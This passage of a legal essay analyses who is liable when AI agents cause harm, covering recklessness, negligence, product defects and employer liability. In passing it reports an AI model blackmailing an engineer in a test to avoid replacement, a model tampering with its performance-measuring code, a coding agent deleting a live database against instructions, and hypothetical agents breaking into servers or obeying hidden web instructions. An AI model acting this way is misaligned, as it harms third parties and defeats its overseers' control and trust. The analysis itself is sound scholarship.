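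Unusually serious consequences are harder to deal with. Suppose the server belongs to a hospital and a patient dies when it fails. Under the Code's rule, which the Alaska court quoted, a result outside the risk that the defendant knew about counts only if it involves the same kind of injury. A death is not the same kind of injury as a stolen file. A would probably be guilty of manslaughter only if it had known that the agent could endanger lives, for example because the agent had already got into a clinic's systems.

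Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should focus on the decision to deploy. They say that developers, and often deployers, know that AI systems can behave unpredictably, and that releasing a powerful one into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the precise harm. Courts have convicted some owners of dangerous dogs of homicide on similar reasoning, but those owners knew that their dogs bit. General knowledge that a system is unpredictable is too vague to meet the Alaska standard, so the argument needs evidence about particular kinds of behaviour.

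### Test results as evidence

Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions did not mention deception. The agents still made up budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints they did not have. In their view, a firm that knows this and sends such an agent into a competitive negotiation can less easily claim to be surprised by a false statement.

Developers publish findings of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version of the test, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The card is good evidence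 that Anthropic knew the model could make threats. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic expected threats in ordinary office work, and it provides almost no evidence about break-ins.

Outsiders sometimes find the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, in some cases by tampering with the code that measured its performance. A prosecutor who relied on such a report would have to prove that somebody at the company had read it. Otherwise the prosecutor could show only that the company should have known about the problem, which is negligence.

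Incidents in real use are stronger evidence that a company knew of a risk. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. After that, Replit could not plausibly deny knowing that its agent might destroy data against instructions. But if a similar incident occurred, the separation of databases would help to show that the company had not disregarded the danger.

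Publication also makes other people aware of the risk. If A reports the rate of break-ins and B reads the report before giving the agent unrestricted internet access, B also consciously runs the risk.

### The incentive not to test

Honest testing can easily miss a rare fault. If A runs the agent 10,000 times before release, the chance of seeing at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^−0.2 ≈ 0.18

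A would need about 150,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a break-in. If one turns up, A will have a record that a prosecutor can show to a jury. A rival that sold the same agent without testing it would have no such record, so under a subjective test of recklessness the rival looks safer from conviction, even though it behaved worse.

A company gains less than it might expect by avoiding a test because it fears the result. It already suspects the danger, and suspecting a substantial risk is being aware of it. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor doesn't need to show the belief in a high probability that wilful blindness requires. The company avoids a finding of recklessness only if the possibility of danger never occurred to its managers, and few AI companies could persuade a jury of that now. Ignorance is also little help in a civil claim where an obvious risk is enough.

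Gervais and Nay suggest that a failure to stress-test an agent in a high-risk field may itself support an inference of awareness. The inference is sound if a company cancelled a test to avoid bad news. But if a company skipped the test because of a deadline, inferring that it knew what the test would have shown would erase the difference between recklessness and negligence.

Legislators can make testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. A developer that skips the tests breaks the law even if they would have found no problems. But A's coding agent might not be powerful enough to fall under such rules, and a company that designs its own tests can choose ones it expects the model to pass.

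The law can also reward companies for acting on what they find. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or culpable conduct, so that companies won't hesitate to fix a dangerous product. Most courts still admit the investigation that led to the repair. A legislature that wanted more testing could protect the results as well, if the company promptly fixed or disclosed any fault it found. It would make no sense to protect a company that found a fault and released the agent anyway, because that company was reckless.

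### Benefits, precautions and rival companies

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters, who accepted that people may run even substantial risks "when the actor seeks to serve a proper purpose". A could argue that its agent saves customers $100 a job, far more than the $10 average loss to strangers.

The comparison is incomplete because A could also have released the agent with more precautions. Suppose that blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would prevent nine break-ins out of ten and cost $1 a job. That precaution would save strangers $9 a job, and the value of the service doesn't justify leaving it out. The benefit can justify only the risk that remains after sensible precautions. The owners of the servers also get nothing from A's agent, unlike a patient who stands to gain from a surgeon's dangerous operation.

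Criminal codes mostly let whoever decides the facts judge whether a risk was acceptable, though a legislature could set fixed rules instead. Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains in a guide that the country's code, which borrowed its concept of recklessness from the American one, expressly makes justification a question of fact. A developer may therefore learn whether its risk was acceptable only after the harm, when a jury decides.

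Competition is usually a poor justification. A lorry driver can't defend speeding by showing that other firms' drivers speed too, and A's wish to keep its market share is no better a defence. But suppose A could prove that its customers would otherwise use a rival agent that breaks into a server once in 10,000 runs. Over 200,000 runs, that agent would enter 20 servers, against 4 for A's. Releasing A's agent would then make strangers safer, which is a proper purpose. However, every company in a race can convince itself that its agent is the safest, and they can't all be right. A would need good evidence about its rival when it decided to release the agent, and would still have no excuse for omitting the $1 precaution.

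### Punishing the release itself

Luck strongly affects ordinary prosecutions for recklessness. If two companies release equally dangerous agents, only the one whose agent happens to kill somebody can face a manslaughter charge. Endangerment offences avoid this by punishing the creation of the risk. Gervais and Nay cite section 211.2 of the Code, under which a person commits a crime by recklessly putting someone else in danger of death or serious bodily injury, even if nobody gets hurt.

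That section wouldn't cover A, whose agent threatens data and money. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create a similar offence of deploying an inadequately controlled AI system, limited to high-risk fields because a broad one would discourage innovation. They regard criminal law as a backstop and think civil liability or regulatory penalties will often suit AI harms better.

An endangerment offence would let prosecutors act before a disaster, while the engineers and their records are still available. It would also strengthen developers' incentive not to test, because with no victim or accident to examine, the case against a developer might rest almost entirely on its own evaluations. The offence would therefore work best alongside compulsory testing.

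### The GUARD Act

A bill before the US Senate comes close to an endangerment offence for chatbots. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote it after parents testified about chatbots and children who had harmed themselves. Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025) reports that a memo on an early draft referred to companies that "knowingly" make sexual AI companions available to minors. The version Hawley introduced in October 2025, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), also covered "reckless disregard".

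The bill as introduced would have made it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot with reckless disregard for the fact that it "poses a risk of" soliciting minors into sexual conduct. Almost any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of that, and its developer knows it, so the clause came close to banning such chatbots. A separate offence covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence.

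The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote both offences. In the version it reported on 11 May 2026, a defendant must know, or recklessly disregard, that the chatbot *engages* minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it "solicits, induces, or coerces" them to commit suicide, self-injury, violence or homicide. No child needs to have been harmed. The committee dropped "design" and "develop", so the offences cover only those who "make publicly available" a chatbot. A company that trains a model and supplies it privately to a deployer would therefore probably not commit either offence, while the deployer could. The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence.

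The new text doesn't define "reckless disregard", though judges would probably require actual awareness because the offences belong to the federal criminal code. It also doesn't specify how often a chatbot must do the forbidden thing, so one conversation in ten million might be enough, and a large service could have several of those a day. Civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. But the bill would not cover A's break-ins, which involve neither sexual material nor an agent urging a child towards violence.

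The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill among enacted laws. The House had meanwhile passed its own children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). If the GUARD Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

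## Negligence and defective products

The owner of the server can win a civil claim for negligence if company A took too little care, even if nobody there noticed the danger. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists what a claimant must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The owner can sue A, firm B and customer C together, but must prove all four elements against each.

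### What developer, deployer and user owe

According to Herbosch, software developers' two main duties are to make the software reliable and to give users adequate instructions. He would hold AI developers to the high standard that applies to professionals, although courts have hesitated to treat programmers as professionals. Every AI agent makes some mistakes, so one bad run doesn't prove that A was careless. A court would look at whether A tested the agent on the kind of work A sold it for, kept accurate logs and told B what could go wrong. If A knew about the break-ins and left them out of its documentation, A breached the duty to instruct even if it had no affordable way to fix the fault.

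B's duty depends more on its relationship with the victim. A hospital owes its patients competent treatment whether or not it uses AI, and a company that answers customers' questions through a chatbot has to take care that the answers are right. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

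Herbosch thinks negligence depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the particular agent for the particular job, and doesn't think that using an AI agent raises the standard of care. The user has to choose an agent that suits the task and then supervise it, which may mean reading every output, checking only the unusual ones or reviewing its performance as a whole. A firm that uses an agent only to double-check its own staff's work will rarely be careless.

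Herbosch's "deployer" includes anyone who relies on an AI system, so the same test applies to C. C asked for an ordinary programming job and probably had no reason to expect a break-in. C would be careless if it saw the agent probing a stranger's network and let it carry on. Herbosch thinks a deployer's responsibility should grow with its understanding of the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain them. But A shouldn't escape responsibility by listing every known fault in a long manual. The server's owner never sees the manual, and C can't do much with a warning that the agent occasionally attacks strangers' systems.

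### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a tug's crew let a barge, the *Anna C*, break loose in New York harbour. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank because nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless in leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless if

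B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose that A can have a second model check every command before the agent runs it. This costs $600,000 a year, or $3 a job, and prevents 90% of the break-ins. Without it, P × L for a year's runs is $2 million. The check deserves credit only for the harm it would prevent, so the comparison is

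$600,000 < 0.9 × $2,000,000 = $1,800,000

and A is careless if it leaves the check out.

Even with the check, the agent would break into a server about once every two and a half years, causing an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If preventing those break-ins would cost another $500,000 a year, A has no duty to do it, and the owners of those servers can't recover from A in negligence. They would need a rule of strict liability, like the one for dangerous activities.

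A's duty also depends on what B does. Suppose B could prevent the same 90% by narrowing the agent's permissions, at a cost of $100,000 a year. If B does so, A's check would save at most $180,000, and A can reasonably omit it. If B doesn't, and A could have predicted this but still omits the check, both have been careless.

The formula also limits how much supervision B owes. If an employee paid $60 an hour needed 15 minutes to read each run, reading all 200,000 runs would cost $3 million a year, which is more than the damage. A rule that pauses the agent before it logs in to an unfamiliar machine would take far less time.

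### Missing numbers and missing customs

A real court wouldn't know P. If the agent broke in once in 150,000 runs instead of once in 50,000, the check would prevent exactly $600,000 of harm a year, and A could argue that it wasn't worth buying. Ordinary testing can barely distinguish the two rates. In 10,000 test runs, A would have an 82% chance of seeing no break-in at the higher rate and a 94% chance at the lower one.

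L can be just as hard to estimate. An average of $500,000 might mean that 99 break-ins in 100 cost $10,000 each and the hundredth costs $49 million. At four break-ins a year, A would wait 25 years on average for the expensive one. Until then, A would record losses of about $40,000 a year, and the check would look like a waste of money.

When judges lack figures, they often look at what careful firms in the trade do, but custom isn't conclusive. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their coal barges off New Jersey. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

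AI companies have hardly any settled customs for a court to follow or reject. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers have to be. According to MultiState, some state proposals would protect companies that follow a risk-management framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. That would give judges a standard to apply, but a company can follow a general framework and still leave out the check that would have stopped the break-in.

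### Proving which failure caused the break-in

The break-in may have resulted from A's training methods, B's broad permissions, C's vague request or instructions that an outsider hid on a web page. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty in identifying the cause, because the user gives the instruction, the developer builds the agent's capabilities, and the system selects its own steps. An expert can't always find the cause by running the job again, since the agent may act differently the second time.

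If A's check, B's restrictions and C's intervention would each have stopped the agent, each omission is a cause, and a court can divide the damages by percentage. The owner must show that the omitted precaution would probably have worked in this case. This is easy to show for a check that prevents 90% of break-ins, because the chance that it would have prevented this one is 90%.

Now suppose that the only available check costs $100,000 a year and prevents 40% of break-ins, which would save strangers $800,000. A is clearly careless to omit it, yet every victim would lose in court because the agent would probably have got in anyway. Herbosch compares the causation problems of AI to those in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. Courts in some American states compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery. If they did the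 same here, each victim would receive 40% of their loss and A would have a reason to buy the check. The House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), so an English claimant would probably get nothing.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

In 1958, two boys in Edinburgh explored a manhole that Post Office workers had left open under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords allowed his claim even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself.

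Herbosch applies the same rule to negligence claims over AI, arguing that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, much as the Alaska Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. State*. This answers the common objection that nobody can predict what an agent will do.

It is hard to decide how broad a category is. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slid into a vat of molten chemical and set off an unexpected reaction that threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because, although burns from a splash were foreseeable, it treated an eruption as a different danger. A could similarly argue that it foresaw faulty code but not burglary.

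Herbosch argues that the possible harms are easy to list because AI systems perform specific tasks. This is true of a tool that reads X-rays, but much less so of a general-purpose agent with a browser and a command line, and he accepts that greater autonomy may eventually make even the category of harm unpredictable. Since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, a developer of coding agents can no longer credibly call break-ins unforeseeable.

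### Losses that are only financial

Even a careless defendant may not have to pay for every loss it causes. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's digger cut the power cable to an English factory. The Court of Appeal awarded damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch. It awarded nothing for the lost profit on four more batches the factory would have melted during the power cut, because that loss was purely economic, meaning it didn't result from damage to the factory's property. American courts apply similar limits. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes bars claims for purely economic loss and that product liability law consistently does.

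This could defeat the claim against A. If the agent corrupts the owner's files, a judge may treat that as property damage, though courts disagree about whether damage to data qualifies. If the agent only reads them, the owner's losses are mostly investigators' and lawyers' fees and lost business. Suppose that only $100,000 of the average $500,000 loss is recoverable. A would then pay at most $400,000 a year. The check costs $600,000 and would save A only $360,000, so A would have a financial reason to omit it even though it prevents $1.8 million of harm.

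In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School proposes changing this rule so that developers owe a duty not to cause economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A model breaking into a server would fit that description. The usual reason for the rule is that one careless act can cause financial losses to an indefinite number of people, but the owner of a hacked server is an obvious and identifiable victim.

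### How jurors judge people who rely on AI

In the United States, juries usually decide whether someone took reasonable care, so it matters what ordinary people think of a professional who follows or overrules an AI system. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

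Participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the system's advice to give standard care, but not similarly lenient towards doctors who gave standard care after rejecting its advice to do something unusual. Participants apparently gave doctors credit both for following normal practice and for following the system's advice, so a doctor who can't do both has no clearly safe option.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein and colleagues later asked 1,334 American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

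| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly when an AI system had made the same mistake than when no AI was involved, and the small differences may be due to chance. They judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had spotted the problem. Telling participants the system's error rates tended to make them more forgiving.

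Reading a short description alone is different from hearing experts and deliberating with eleven other people. Still, if overruling a correct warning looks so much worse than never having had one, as the results suggest, a deployer's employees who supervise AI may have an incentive to defer to it even when their own judgement is better. They would then add little as a safeguard. B's lawyers would also want the jury to hear how many of the agent's warnings had been false alarms.

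### An objective standard for agents without intentions

Another advantage of negligence in AI cases is that nobody has to attribute a state of mind to a machine, because jurors compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also of Yale, warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules depending on intention might give immunity to anyone who acts through AI. They would instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the technology.

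Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American politician who sues over a false story must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model that invents a bribery scandal has no malice for the politician to prove. Ayres and Balkin argue that the malice rule exists to avoid frightening people out of public debate, and that a program can't be frightened. They would treat the model like a defective product and consider whether its makers took sensible steps, such as installing filters. For copyright, they would protect companies that do enough to reduce infringement, even if some output still infringes.

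Objective standards work well for reducing risk or paying victims, but are less suitable when the state wants to send someone to prison. One of the standards they mention presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which in a criminal court would turn A's negligence into intent. They also don't settle which objective standard to choose. A company that takes every reasonable precaution would owe nothing under negligence but the full loss under strict liability.

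### Whether tort law is enough

Herbosch would only adjust tort law for AI agents, because he thinks courts have already dealt with similar unpredictability in medicine and complex machinery. But he doesn't think negligence alone is enough. Victims usually can't do anything to avoid the harm, so he would make developers and deployers bear nearly all of it. At one point he calls strict liability necessary, but shortly afterwards he rejects it for deployers as too inflexible and would instead judge them by what the developer had told them.

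Ramakrishnan defends negligence more strongly in some ways. He prefers it to strict liability partly because a developer captures only some of the benefit of its model. Suppose A's agent also repairs free software that thousands of firms use. Strict liability would make A pay for all the harm to strangers, but the strangers who benefit would pay A nothing. Herbosch recognises the same problem but suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies to offset it.

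Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction rule. Under this rule, if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim's case would reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. English judges did something similar in 1863 for a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window, because barrels don't normally fall unless someone has been careless. The rule would help the owner of the server, who can't inspect A's training process. A could still show the jury what precautions it had taken.

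Yet Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate and in some ways perverse, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. The test for recklessness can have the same effect. A can't plead ignorance in a negligence claim, but the owner must still prove what proper testing would have revealed, and there may be no evidence if nobody did the testing. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

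Very large disasters cause a separate problem, because A can lose only what it has. If A is worth $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but A's own expected cost is only $1 million. A would therefore save money by not spending $10 million to prevent the disaster.

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new rules. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would be more effective. Herbosch makes a good case that those laws can accommodate AI agents. Ramakrishnan's objection is harder to answer, because judges can adapt negligence law and still lack the test results they need to apply it.

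### Design defects

A claimant can also sue over a defect in the product rather than the company's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like a cracked bottle. It has a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions, and a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, so that every copy has the same problem.

A maker is strictly liable for manufacturing defects. For design defects, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is very close to the Hand formula. The second model that checks commands is an alternative design, and it is reasonable because it costs $600,000 and prevents $1.8 million of harm. A jury that finds A's design defective on this test will usually have found that A was careless too. Some states also let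 jurors consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which depends less on costs.

Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make A strictly liable. A would answer that every copy of its model is identical and works as built, so any fault lies in the design. The owner might reply that customers buy individual runs of the model, so one bad run in 50,000 is a manufacturing defect, like one cracked bottle in 50,000. Courts would probably find A's argument more natural, but accepting it would leave victims to prove what a better design would have looked like.

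A court must also accept that an AI agent is a product. Product law developed around physical goods, and a developer that hosts its model and charges for the output looks more like a service provider. Herbosch nevertheless expects courts to apply product law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI* (2025), the mother of a teenager who had killed himself brought a product liability claim over a chatbot, and a federal court in Florida let it proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

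Some legislators would rather settle the question by statute. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill has been before an Assembly committee since October 2026. Because it covers only injuries to users, it would not help a third party whose server an agent enters.

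### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems whether customers download them or use them online, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and judges must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

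The Directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Suppose that A's agent enters a student's home computer in Lyon and deletes her photographs. Once she has presented a plausible claim, she can ask the court to order A to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the agent was defective if A fails to comply, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the agent was defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

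A might hand over thousands of pages of logs that no expert can interpret. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the student has shown that the missing element is at least likely. A can rebut any of these presumptions. The student still needs evidence, but the presumptions place much of the burden of the system's obscurity on A.

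A company in Lyon with the same complaint would get nothing under the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. Most of the $2 million that A's agent costs strangers each year probably falls on businesses, which would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

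B counts as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it. Otherwise, the Directive leaves B's liability for careless permissions and C's liability for careless instructions to national law.

### The AI LEAD and CLAIM Acts

The main American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a toy car. If the car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

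The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* shows how closely design defects and negligence have merged. It makes a developer liable for failing to use reasonable care in design, and requires the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury could infer that a defect existed without identifying it if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The Act's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so A couldn't argue that nobody had designed the break-ins.

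A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they took all possible care. The bill leaves unclear how this clause relates to the one on design. If the strict liability clause also covers design defects, claimants will use it whenever they can, and the reasonable-care test will matter much less. If it covers only departures from the intended design, it may rarely apply to AI agents, because copies of an agent are identical.

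The bill counts financial injury as harm, so purely economic loss would not be the obstacle it is in ordinary tort claims. But the bill lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as parties who may sue. A company that owns a hacked server might have to persuade an attorney general to act, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The definition of a deployer is broad enough to cover private users such as C. If B merely gave the agent more access than was sensible, in a way A had intended to allow, B could usually be dismissed from the case if A was in court and could pay. If A was bankrupt or out of reach, B could have to pay instead. This helps victims find a solvent defendant, but gives B little reason to set permissions carefully while A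 is solvent. State negligence law could still apply to B, because the bill displaces only state laws that conflict with it.

The bill would cover lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Applying it to earlier harms would compensate victims but couldn't change the precautions developers had taken. Like the GUARD Act, the bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it becomes law first. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would go further on deployers by requiring them, as well as developers, to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

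Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The owner of the hacked server is such a third party, having no contract with A, B or C. A law that eased the burden of proof would help the owner show which precaution A had missed, while one that did not require proof of carelessness would also cover break-ins that still happen after A has bought every precaution worth its cost.

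## Employers' liability applied to AI agents

Even if company A buys the second model that checks its agent's commands, there will still be a few break-ins for which nobody can sue A in negligence. If one of A's human programmers had broken into the server while working on a customer's job, A would probably have to pay, however careful it had been. Lawyers call this form of vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", and several scholars want to extend it to AI agents.

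If A counted as the agent's employer, it would owe strangers $200,000 a year, or $1 a job, for the break-ins the check doesn't prevent, on top of the $3 a job it pays for the check. A would still buy the check, because without it A would owe $10 a job. The server's owner would no longer have to work out which precaution A had missed, and A's prices would reflect the harm its agent does.

### What the claimant has to prove

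The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a legal wrong, and did so within the scope of employment.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises the law on acting for others, defines an employee as someone whose employer has the right to control how they work. A householder who hires a plumber can specify the result but not the methods, so the plumber is an independent contractor and the householder usually isn't liable for the plumber's carelessness. An employee doesn't have to be paid. English courts also apply employers' liability to relationships that merely resemble employment. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager, and the UK Supreme Court held the ministry liable although the prisoner had no employment contract. The lack of a contract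 or salary is therefore not the main obstacle to applying employers' liability to AI agents.

The second requirement causes more trouble. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he didn't know about had starved his brain of glucose. The Court of Appeal held that he had not been careless. An employer takes over liability for an employee's wrong, and the driver had committed none, so his employer owed the shop's owners nothing.

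### Three tests for the scope of employment

Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement*, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they start an independent course of conduct "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose of the employer". Disobeying an order isn't enough on its own. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a rival bus. The company was held liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. By contrast, a New York appeal court, in a decision published by FindLaw, refused to hold a firm liable for investment advice that had allegedly cost an investor over $300,000, because the man who gave the advice was acting for his own gain.

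Under a second test, an employer is liable for accidents that "may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities", whatever the employee's purpose. Judge Henry Friendly applied this test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). One night in 1963, a drunk Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship, which was in a Brooklyn dry dock for repairs, and turned wheels on the dock wall that opened valves. The dock flooded, and the ship slid off its supports and partly sank. This did nothing for the Coast Guard, but Friendly held the government liable because sailors who come back drunk and damage the dock are a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had instead burned down the bar where he had been drinking.

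California's rule is similar. According to Plaintiff Magazine (2016), its courts no longer require that the employee meant to serve the employer. An act is within the scope of employment if it is reasonably related to the employee's tasks or reasonably foreseeable in light of the business. The jury ordinarily decides whether an act meets this test, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2003).

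English judges look for a close connection between the wrong and the job. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys who lived there. The House of Lords held his employer liable because it had entrusted the boys' care to him, even though the abuse was the opposite of what it paid him to do. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the connection was not close enough. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain, was given the job of sending payroll data on nearly 100,000 colleagues to an outside accounting firm. He also put the data online because he had a grudge against the company. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable, because the job had only given Skelton the opportunity to pursue a personal vendetta.

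### A forbidden shortcut and an unrelated errand

Assume for now that firm B is the agent's employer. Customer C asks for a program that needs a particular code library. B's standing instructions forbid the agent to log in to outside machines, but it finds the library on a stranger's server, guesses the password and copies the library. The break-in is within the scope of employment under all three tests. It was a step in the assigned work, and B's prohibition doesn't change that, just as the bus company's didn't. Agents that look for ways around obstacles are also a characteristic risk of B's business, and the break-in is closely connected with the job.

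Suppose instead that the agent uses the stranger's server to mine cryptocurrency, which does nothing for C's program. The *Restatement* makes the employee's intention decisive, and it is unclear how to apply that test to an AI agent. If the agent has no intentions, it never intends to serve B, and every independent course of conduct is outside the scope of employment. A judge could instead check the agent's logs for a link between the mining and the task, and wouldn't find one. An English court might also find B not liable, because B had only provided the opportunity. But the judges in *Morrison* relied heavily on Skelton's vendetta, a motive that an agent doesn't have.

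Under *Bushey*, B would probably have to pay. Friendly's example of the bar depends on the sailor having a life away from his ship. But an agent does nothing unless somebody runs it, so its odd behaviour is a risk of the business of running agents. The same reasoning would cover an agent that follows instructions an outsider has hidden on a web page.

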